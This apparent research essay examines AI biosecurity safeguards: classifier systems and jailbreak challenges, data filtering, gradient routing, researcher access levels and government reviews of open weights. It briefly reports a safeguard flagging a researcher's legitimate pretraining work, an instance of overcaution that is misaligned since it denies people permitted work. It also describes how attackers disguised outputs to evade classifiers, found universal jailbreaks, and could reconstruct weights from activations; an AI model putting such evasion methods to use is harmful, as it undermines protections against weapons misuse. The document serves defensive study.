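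The classifiers blocked far more attacks than Claude's refusal training did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a helpful-only model and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype was impractical as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai.

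The second system was practical to run, but it covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks rather than human attackers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system used 23.7% more computing power.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in a week. Four got through all eight questions, and the company judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

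That result weakens one of the team's arguments. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that an attacker who gets a detailed answer only some of the time will fail at a long process. As a simplified example, an attacker with an independent 60% chance at each of ten steps would get all ten answers only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the time. But the chances aren't independent when a single universal jailbreak works on most of the steps.

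### The 2026 successor

Attackers learned to disguise Claude's answers so that they looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange" classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the cost, they first sent all traffic through a cheaper classifier, and later replaced that with an even cheaper probe of Claude's activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

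final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
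| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final classifier system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In 1,736 hours of testing, participants made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

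The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, so one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The result also depends on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers and no probe, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

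Anthropic also reports an 87% fall in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% figure from early 2025. Refusals fell by about a third relative to the first-generation system in the same study.

### Safeguards in commercial products

Anthropic switched on its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model could. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the other layers of defence. Slower and more accurate monitors look for abuse after the fact, contractors search forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and the company retrains its classifiers when it learns of a new attack. It also pays outsiders to report universal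 jailbreaks. Customers with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results from before the launch. The classifiers blocked:

- 100% of the material from an internal trial on planning an attack
- 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions
- 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test
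- 64.6% of WMDP

Anthropic did not try to block everything in the last two public tests, because they leave out the most dangerous material. The company warned that its deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones people had spent thousands of hours attacking, and might be less robust. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

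A model can have a low average refusal rate and still often refuse biologists' harmless questions. In an experiment on quick retraining, Anthropic cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce these errors.

OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes the company listing refusal training, always-on classifiers, monitors that reason about a conversation, and enforcement against abusive users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that a fast classifier recognised 96% of biology-related content and a reasoning monitor caught 84% of content about weapons. If the monitor sees only what the classifier passes on, and the two make mistakes independently, together they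 catch about 0.96 × 0.84 ≈ 81%. Somebody who needs dozens of answers would have many chances to be caught, unless the same way of disguising requests worked every time.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside critique, notes that testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, which leaves it unclear how hard the next ones are to find. OpenAI has continued to add layers of safeguards for later models. For GPT-5.6, it describes new classifiers that read the model's activations, though its account concerns hacking, not biology.

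These outer layers don't protect a model once someone else has its weights, and Anthropic's report lists theft as a way around its safeguards. The company therefore tightened its security at the same time, for example by limiting how fast data can leave its systems.

### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

Closed laboratories have also worked on safeguards that would survive a release or a theft. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic that used a small classifier to score every document in a pretraining dataset. They removed the documents that scored as most harmful and trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the filter. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed this share of the model's margin over chance:

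(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. Anthropic's filter had a modest effect, close to what outsiders found. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the margin on its cleaned set of biology questions. The tests differ, but nothing suggests that Anthropic's private resources gave it a much better filter.

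The team's most useful finding for other researchers may be that the method that was most accurate on test documents did not improve the filtering. That method was prompting a large Claude model to apply the written rules. When they used it as a second check on documents that the small classifier had flagged, the filtered model's score on dangerous subjects rose slightly. They suspect that the test documents, which an AI model had written, differed too much from real ones. They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues examined in a study the same month.

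A filter has to find nearly all the dangerous text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to make mistakes in labelling less costly. Like GRAM, which came later, their method confines most of what a model learns about a dangerous subject to weights the developer can delete:

1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the subject.
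2. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only the reserved weights.
3. For some of the text labelled harmless, training switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. The remaining text, which may include dangerous documents that nobody spotted, trains all the weights as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights. The team showed this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Even when the labels missed 40% of the Spanish text, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about 2% of the missed text.

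The team then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 350 steps of further training, the same number as after strict data filtering, compared with 50 after unlearning with RMU. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Shilov and colleagues caution that their models were too small for tests such as WMDP, and they expect that a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

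A company could use a single training run to give vetted biosecurity researchers the version with the reserved weights and everyone else the version without them. GRAM extends this to several subjects. With four modules, a developer can choose among 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Producing all of them by filtering would take 16 separate training runs. Anthropic says it isn't sure it will ever use GRAM in its commercial models.

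### How much did the laboratories owe to open research?

Each project combined private and public resources in a different way.

| Work | Models | Public research and data it used | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude | Published jailbreaks, public chat logs | The general method, on another model |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Claude | The same kinds of data, plus earlier work on probes | The general method, on another model |
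| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic models of undisclosed size | WMDP and other public tests | The general method, with their own data |
| Shilov and colleagues | Models of up to 254 million parameters, trained for the purpose | An earlier localisation method, Wikipedia, a public story collection | Nearly everything, from published code |

The original classifiers depended least on open weights. They grew out of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic training method, and the team could count false refusals on real customer traffic, which outside researchers lack. A ban on open weights probably would not have stopped this project.

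The successor has closer ties to open-model research. Cunningham and colleagues describe their probe-training method as closely related to one that McKenzie and colleagues used on the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic also credits its own interpretability research, and its staff had access to Claude's activations. The public work may have saved them time, but they could probably have built the probes without it.

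Work on safeguards inside the weights draws more heavily on open-model research. Chen and colleagues measured success with WMDP, which Li and colleagues had developed and tested on open models. Shilov and colleagues improved on *Gradient Routing*, a 2024 method that Cloud and others had already tested on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model, and compared their results with RMU, which also came from open-model research. They did not need a powerful open-weight model, but they didn't use Claude's weights either. In this area, the laboratory's published work is much like a university's in its use of small models, public data and code that others can run.

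### Who can check the results?

Anyone with an account can try to break a deployed classifier. In Anthropic's public challenge, outsiders found a universal jailbreak within a week without seeing any weights. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have also attacked versions of the system. OpenAI gave the UK institute access to test the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

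But a successful attack exposes one weakness without showing how many others remain. Outsiders can't confirm the refusal rates or computing costs. They also can't check the 100% block rate for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic keeps the test questions private. For the filtering experiment, they don't even know the size of the models.

The laboratories have serious reasons for this secrecy. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system to keep it secure, since a filter is easier to evade when an attacker knows exactly how it works. Anthropic does not publish the specific threats that worry it most, because doing so might encourage someone to attempt them. It also removed proprietary information and unfinished analyses from its safeguards report.

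Commercial reasons also explain some of the companies' secrecy, especially about pretraining data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that the companies could filter their data, "and who knows if they do it". Security is a strong reason to withhold threat scenarios but a weak one to withhold a fact such as the size of an experimental model.

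Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether a safeguard is running everywhere it should be. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Nobody could have discovered this by testing the public version of Claude.

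## Could controlled access for researchers replace open weights?

Structured access is meant to let outsiders examine a model without receiving its weights, usually through an API or a secure facility. It could let them check much more of what closed laboratories report, and could in principle support nearly all safeguard research on finished models. By early 2026, however, companies had offered only part of the access this research needs, and mainly to a few organisations that test models for dangerous abilities.

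### How the idea developed

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a weights file is both information, which people can copy and alter, and a tool, which they can use. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information. It can decide who uses the model and for what, and it can stop users from modifying the model to get round those limits. Shevlane compared this to laboratories that make DNA to order and screen customers' requests.

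He expected researchers to need more than prompts. A developer could vet a researcher's proposed changes to a model and let the researcher make them remotely. A researcher could also send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, which the developer would run before returning the results. Li and colleagues proposed a simpler form of structured access for biology, in which approved virologists and red-teamers could use a model that had not undergone unlearning.

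Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), a study of what model access safety research uses. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' behaviour or abilities used only an API, compared with one of the 51 papers on other subjects, such as interpretability and training models to behave well. The rest used open models, models built by the researchers' own organisations, or a mixture. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. The sample ends in April 2023 and leans towards work from AI companies, but it shows that safety research beyond evaluation relied little on ordinary commercial APIs.

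Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) explained in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* why auditors need to do more than send prompts. Prompts can reveal faults, but no number of them can prove that a model has none. An auditor limited to prompts cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. White-box access also lets auditors search for weaknesses more efficiently.

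Their paper also describes "de facto white-box access", in which outsiders run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. According to the paper's comparison, this permits every technique for testing a finished model that full white-box access does. On that view, safeguard researchers need to be able to use the weights but don't need their own copy.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, arguing that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. Since this is only a minimum, the position is compatible with the view that some audits need deeper access.

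### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before. The five authors include O'Brien and Casper, who led two of the main studies of open-weight safeguards.

| Level | What an outside tester can do | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts, including to a helpful-only version; read the model's reasoning; switch safety classifiers off | A tester misuses the unguarded model |
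| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tune the model on any data; see the probability of each output token; see how the classifiers respond | A tester works out parts of the model's design, or leaked findings help attackers |
| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; train the model with a custom loss function; inspect the classifiers directly | A tester reconstructs some of the weights |

The risk at the third level follows from simple algebra. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of activations, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*:

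*y* = *W* *x*

Suppose a researcher can see both *x* and *y*, and records as many independent examples as *x* has entries. With the inputs arranged as the columns of a table *X* and the outputs as the columns of *Y*, the weights are

*W* = *Y* *X*⁻¹

If *x* has 8,000 entries, about 8,000 tokens of text could be enough to recover that table. Casper and colleagues (2024) warn of this kind of reconstruction. A research service can reduce the danger by returning only the results of an analysis. For example, Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from.

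Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, which have each offered parts of it before. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box access on a closed model. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only about a week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

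Even 20 working days would be short for safeguard research. Independent researchers took months to correct the claims made for RMU and TAR. The three levels suit a tester judging a particular model before launch, but a research group developing a method may need the same model for a year.

### What each kind of research needs

The table applies these distinctions to the main kinds of safeguard research.

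| Research | Least access it needs | Where this could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt testing | Black-box access, ideally also to a helpful-only version | API |
| Safety fine-tuning | Training on the researcher's own data | API with a fine-tuning service, if the provider accepts the data |
| Unlearning and tamper resistance | Custom loss functions, then repeated attempts to restore the knowledge | Secure facility, vetted download or a far more flexible API |
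| Activation studies | Reading and changing activations as the model runs | Remote white-box service, secure facility or vetted download |
| Data filtering | Training data, code and computing power | Only retraining will do |

An ordinary fine-tuning service is too limited for unlearning. For example, customers can't apply RMU if they can upload examples but can't choose the loss function or which layers to train.

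Researchers disagree about whether activation studies could also be done through an API. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said that interpretability researchers currently need "everything", including full access to the code. Another thought it possible to map some of a model's structure without seeing the actual numbers. Casper and colleagues describe a possible compromise, in which researchers develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to be run on the real one.

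A secure facility avoids much of this engineering because researchers can work directly with the weights on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. On-site work suits an inspection better than a doctoral project because someone has to pay for travel and supervision.

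A vetted download gives researchers the most freedom, but it depends on every recipient keeping the file secure. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts how Meta shared the first LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Toh and Jain nevertheless suggest gated downloads for some research models, with identity checks and monitoring. The developer would know who received a copy but would have no control over it afterwards, so vetted downloads make sense only for models whose leak would be tolerable.

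Outsiders cannot test a new pretraining filter on a finished model, however much access they have. But a company that has already trained matching models with and without a filter, as Anthropic and Moonshot have, could let outsiders compare them. Bucknall and Trager recommend offering families of related models through a research API. Outsiders could then measure the gap between two versions and, if the API allowed fine-tuning, how quickly further training closes it. This would answer many of the questions that OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss left open.

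To judge a filter, researchers also need to know what it removed. At the first two levels of access described by Charnock and colleagues, a tester learns which subjects and sources the developer excluded from the training data. Only the third level adds a detailed breakdown of the data and an explanation of how the developer selected it. No leading company appeared to have gone beyond the first level on this point.

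### What researchers can get in 2026

Government institutes have some of the best access. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and its American counterpart, CAISI, has voluntary testing agreements with leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown the two institutes multiple versions of their safeguards, known weaknesses, and classifier scores for particular requests. Specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular also test models for the companies.

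University researchers usually get less access. OpenAI has subsidised API use for some of them, which lowers the cost of prompt studies but doesn't give them access to the model's internals. Anthropic's exemptions from its biology filters can help a vaccine researcher use Claude, but they don't help a computer scientist who wants to find where Claude stores its knowledge of viruses.

Other services offer deeper access, but to open models. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker lets customers fine-tune models with short Python programs while the company manages the hardware. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), customers could choose a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, far larger than the seven- and eight-billion-parameter models common in unlearning research. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic service, hosts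 large open models and lets researchers read and change their activations remotely.

Both services show that much white-box research can run on somebody else's computers. A company could build something similar for its closed models. For now, though, these services depend on open models, so a ban on new open releases would leave them with ageing models unless closed developers provided access to theirs.

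Thinking Machines Lab proposes controlled access as a stage on the way to releasing a model's weights. A developer would begin with options such as a monitored API, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and would widen access only as the evidence supported it. Researchers could study a strong model and prepare defences before attackers had the weights. The company warns that developers must move through the stages quickly, or the lessons will be out of date.

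Thinking Machines moved quickly in its own first attempt at this approach. When it launched Inkling on 15 July 2026, it previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had released those weights by 31 July. Two weeks is enough time to look for obvious problems but not to develop a safeguard. The approach would help research more if a developer held back a riskier model for months and gave outsiders fine-tuning access in the meantime.

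Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* is a step toward controlled access for researchers. It invites work on whether classifiers can find hazardous training documents without discarding much harmless science, and suggests using fine-tuning access to measure whether filtering out those documents reduces dangerous uplift.

The rules on who qualifies for access favour testers over researchers developing new methods. The European code commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access, but does not define what counts as sufficient. Toh and Jain would open their middle tier to safety researchers, with stricter identity checks as models become more capable, and reserve the top tier for vetted organisations. A university group working on unlearning could register for the middle tier but might struggle to qualify for the top one, especially if it had no contract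 with the developer and no secure offices.

### What researchers would gain and lose

Controlled access would mainly help by letting researchers study stronger models. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees raised the problem of studying abilities that appear only in the largest models. One said that even the best open models of the time were borderline adequate for some projects and hard to run. The gap between open models and the strongest closed ones is smaller now, but it still matters for testing safeguards against advanced skills.

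Controlled access would also make dangerous experiments safer, because the developer could log what researchers do with a helpful-only model and withdraw it if it turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

In return, researchers would need permission from a company whose claims they may want to challenge. Rosati and colleagues needed nobody's permission to try a new attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, but under controlled access they would have had to apply to run it. A company could prevent such work without refusing the request, by answering late or leaving out a function the experiment needs.

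Controlled access would also make publishing harder. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers share sensitive details of a model only with researchers who promise not to pass them on, which they concede could limit what those researchers can publish. There may be good reasons to keep the details of an attack on a biological safeguard private. But other scientists can't evaluate a finding that a safeguard failed if the contract bars researchers from reporting how large the model was or how much retraining it took to defeat the safeguard.

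Testers also need legal protection, because they have to send the kinds of requests that a company's terms of use forbid, and an automated system may close their accounts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called on developers to offer researchers a faster appeals process and to adopt a safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who break such rules in good faith. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private machine has no account to lose, although the licence may still restrict what they do.

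Results become harder to reproduce when a company changes or retires a model, so Bucknall and Trager ask for old versions to stay online. By contrast, researchers can still use the original Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model. Bucknall and Trager also describe a researcher who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method and learned after publication that the developer had not used it.

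Cost doesn't favor either approach as clearly. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that API experiments get expensive when a study needs statistically significant results. But running the largest open models is also expensive, and a university that uses a hosted service may not need to buy the hardware. Cost would be a strong objection to controlled access only if companies charged researchers full commercial prices.

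Researchers outside the United States might lose the most. Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups among the main threats for nearly every kind of deliberate attack they consider, so a careful company would screen applicants by country and institution. In 2025, the US government refocused CAISI on national security. A scientist in China, or in a country with no AI institute of its own, would probably find it harder to get into a secure facility in California than to download an open-weight model such as Qwen.

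Filters can also hinder researchers who use a closed model as an assistant instead of studying it. O'Brien reported in 2026 that Claude Fable's safeguards flagged some of his work on pretraining, especially when he asked the model to analyse how efficiently his chips were running. These safeguards concerned AI development, not biology. The model still managed his training runs without trouble, and he did not yet know how much using a weaker model for the blocked tasks would matter. The example is small, but it shows a filter that could not reliably identify his work as safety research.

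Such restrictions matter more as AI does a larger share of research. *Model access for third-parties* argues that the gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders can use may widen, and calls for equal access to become a priority for independent safety groups. Open models would reduce the effect of such a gap because they give outsiders a research assistant that no company can withdraw.

Several proposals would take decisions about access away from the developer. Shevlane suggests a central service that hosts many companies' models and sets common rules for their use. Bucknall and Trager propose a board, independent of the company's research, to review each application, and Mozilla asks governments to create an independently run programme. Any of these would address the concern that a company could choose its own critics. They would also need money, staff who understand both AI and biosecurity,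 and either the companies' consent or a law requiring their cooperation.

An independent body would also need an agreed basis for its decisions. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues found no widely accepted framework that matched each kind of evaluation to the access it requires and the security risks it brings. Their own framework, which Google supported, covers only evaluations of closed models.

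## How have governments weighed the research benefits of open weights?

A US government review in July 2024 advised against restricting open weights for the time being, partly because restrictions could slow safety research. It gave examples of that research but did not measure how much of it needed open weights. Later government statements and expert reports also accept that open weights help safety research but do not estimate how much, although the evidence on biological risk has grown.

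### What the US review covered

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful AI models with widely available weights and report back to him. The department did this through its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It then published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

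The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and is good at dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to be good at them. One such task is making it much easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. NTIA took this definition to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The agency counted only "marginal" risks and benefits, which had to meet three conditions:

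1. They differ between models with open weights and models without them.
2. They are greater than those of other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models.
3. They come from future releases, over and above the weights that are already public.

These conditions are hard for safeguard research to meet. A study that retrains Zephyr-7B does not meet the second condition because the model is small, or the third because anyone can already download it. The table shows how the size limit applies to some of the main safeguard studies from before and after the review.

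| Research | Models | Over 10 billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B | Two of the three |
| Tamper resistance with TAR | Llama 3 8B | No |
| The refusal direction | 13 chat models, 1.8 to 72 billion parameters | Some |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Models with 6.9 billion parameters | No |
| Black and colleagues' test of Evo 2 | Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | No |
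| OpenAI's worst-case test | gpt-oss-120b | Yes |

NTIA listed the exclusion of many capable small models as a limitation of its review. It noted that Llama 3 8B, which Meta released after the order, outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The review therefore covered Llama 2 70B but not Llama 3 8B, the model used to develop TAR.

The agency did not apply the limit strictly, and doing so would have excluded much of the evidence on both risks and benefits. It discussed small biological design tools because of the danger they might pose. It also gave Security-BERT, a small model for detecting cyberattacks, as one example of a benefit, and cited a comment that praised efficiency research on Mistral 7B.

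### What it said about safety research

In its discussion of public safety, NTIA says open weights let universities, non-profits and individuals without models of their own take part in safety research. Its examples are finding and fixing vulnerabilities, studying why watermarks in AI-generated text fail, and working on interpretability. It also says that most useful testing of a model requires the weights, and that access to them helps outsiders check a developer's safety tests.

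The agency is more cautious about the benefits for innovation and research. Open weights make it easier for academics to contribute and to reproduce each other's results, but the agency thinks the net benefit "may be limited" because researchers also need computing power and training data. The history of data filtering research fits this view, since researchers could not have done that work with downloaded weights alone.

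The agency cites six papers to support the public-safety argument. They cover machine-written fake news, watermarks, training on human feedback, removing concepts from a model's internals, red-teaming and automated attacks. None is about biology. These examples show what kinds of research people do, but not how much of it required open weights.

In a public comment, EleutherAI cited a Google study of how language models memorise their training text. The researchers wrote that the study "would not have been possible" without the complete release of EleutherAI's training data and its GPT-Neo models. This is useful evidence because Google had its own models and still relied on EleutherAI's. However, the researchers credited the training data as well as the models, so their statement supports releasing both more than it supports releasing weights alone.

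Many of the comments came from organisations with an interest in the outcome. EleutherAI and the software company Databricks publish open models, and Hugging Face hosts them. The RAND Corporation also told the agency that publishing weights can help safety research, but said that structured access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk. NTIA quotes this argument in an endnote but does not estimate how much research could move to structured access. In another endnote, it quotes CSET as saying that "more research is needed" to determine what kinds of research open weights make possible.

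### What it said about biological risk

On biological and other weapons, the review found no current model, open or closed, that gave people more help than they could find on the internet. It relied heavily on RAND's small planning trial. NTIA expected that future models might be more dangerous, especially those trained on specialised data or much better at multi-step reasoning.

The review barely discusses biosecurity safeguard research separately. It says that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before release might work, but that the relative effectiveness of different safeguards is poorly understood. It cites the WMDP paper and a paper on how to evaluate unlearning for this. The agency uses this research on open models as evidence about safeguards, but doesn't discuss it as an example of what open weights made possible. It treats the *BadLlama* study the same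 way, citing it on how cheaply people can remove safeguards.

The timing explains some of this. TAR appeared the month after the review, the first independent corrections of RMU came soon after that, and *Deep Ignorance* appeared a year after the review. In July 2024, the agency could have described WMDP as a benefit of open models, but it could not yet have shown how outsiders used public weights to discover that unlearning was weaker than it looked.

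In its comments, CSET explained that academic laboratories had developed most biological design tools and released them openly. Many of these laboratories lack the time, money and equipment to run an API, so requiring them to withhold weights could make it harder for them to share their tools at all. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security emphasised the risk, noting that less than a month after the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, someone had fine-tuned it on proteins from a class of viruses that infect humans. The centre wanted the government to have export controls ready, but did not ask for them to be imposed immediately.

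### Why it recommended monitoring

NTIA considered three policies:

- **Restrict weights.** The government could ban some releases, require licences or control exports. This might keep dangerous abilities from some attackers, but it could slow research on safety, and releases would continue in countries without similar rules.
- **Monitor models and prepare to act.** This would preserve most of the benefits while the government built up evidence and expertise, but it would cost money and place demands on companies.
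- **Accept or promote openness.** This would place the lightest burden on developers and might help academic research most, but it would leave the government less able to understand or reduce the risks.

The NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models after concluding that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but also did not show that they would never be appropriate. The accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024), limits the advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

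Part of NTIA's reasoning was that banning releases would cut off evidence the government needed to judge the risks. But it acknowledged that evidence of danger might arrive only after a release, when nobody can recall the weights. It therefore proposed auditing closed models, whose abilities usually appear in open models later. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to some of them.

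This plan depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Most commenters who estimated the lag in 2024 put it at six to 18 months, while Meta and EleutherAI said it was hard or impossible to predict. Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026 was four months, which leaves little time to test a closed model, agree on a rule and apply it before an open model catches up.

The review also includes an example grid that officials might use to decide when to act, based on how much training someone would need to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. If a person with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that suppliers sell without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. The agency says elsewhere that officials should fully consider the benefits of open models when they set such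 thresholds. However, the grid includes no measure of those benefits, so an official who followed it could restrict a model without considering which defensive studies would stop.

### Government positions since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration took a more favourable view of open models. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, says the government should encourage them. It calls them essential for academic research, because rigorous experiments often require a model's weights and training data. The plan states the research benefit more firmly than the 2024 review did, but gives no measurements to support it.

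The plan also warns that AI could help malicious people make dangerous pathogens. In response, it proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA and testing frontier systems for national security risks. It does not propose withholding weights or discuss whether research on open models could reduce the biological risk.

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute took part in *Deep Ignorance* in 2025 and in the 2026 study of filtered protein models. Both teams considered biological misuse a serious enough risk to justify training many models from scratch. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models, but the protein team kept its weights private. The institute shared these decisions with other organisations, and neither paper states British policy, but the two decisions suggest that the value of releasing weights for research varies from project to project.

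Competition with China has also changed the American debate. In 2024, NTIA worried that rival countries would build on American open models, many of which were better than most closed models developed elsewhere. Since then, Chinese developers have become the main suppliers of open models. NTIA had also warned that a US restriction would leave the risks in place if other countries kept releasing weights. Hedlin makes a similar argument against a ban.

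That argument concerns who supplies open models. A rule against using Chinese models would affect safeguard researchers very differently from a rule against new American releases, because many experiments now run on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Mozilla reported in 2026 that Washington had decided against a ban, which is consistent with the 2024 advice.

### What the international expert reports say

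Two international reports from 2026 draw on a wider range of scientists, but neither is a statement of government policy. Bengio and colleagues wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and the UK AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat. The writers had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. India's technology minister does give a government view in a foreword, calling "responsible openness" of AI models essential.

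In their report, Bengio and colleagues accept that open weights have significant benefits for research, especially for people with few resources. They go further than the 2024 US review on biological risk, writing that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though they want larger studies to confirm this.

Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about specialised biological tools. They cite a study that found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of these high-risk tools were fully open source. This means about 14% of the highest-performing tools were both high-risk and fully open source. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between restricting such tools and supporting their beneficial development as difficult, and do not take a side.

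The second report, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), sets out priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. They call it a scientific consensus and "not a policy document". They list safety research among the benefits of open weights and warn that keeping some models closed might significantly hinder open science, but they do not say how much research would be lost.

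The Singapore Consensus warns that AI systems have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and that people can consistently get past the safeguards. Its priorities include shared filters for training data, unlearning that resists tampering, and trials that measure how much a model helps an attacker. Much of the evidence behind the filtering and unlearning priorities comes from research on open models. For example, the Consensus cites *Deep Ignorance* on the durability of filtering, and Casper and colleagues on how quickly unlearning fails. These studies illustrate the research benefit much better than its general statement that open models enable safety research.

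| Text | Status | Research benefit | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Advice from a government agency | Real, but perhaps limited without data and computing | No added help from models in 2024; future models uncertain |
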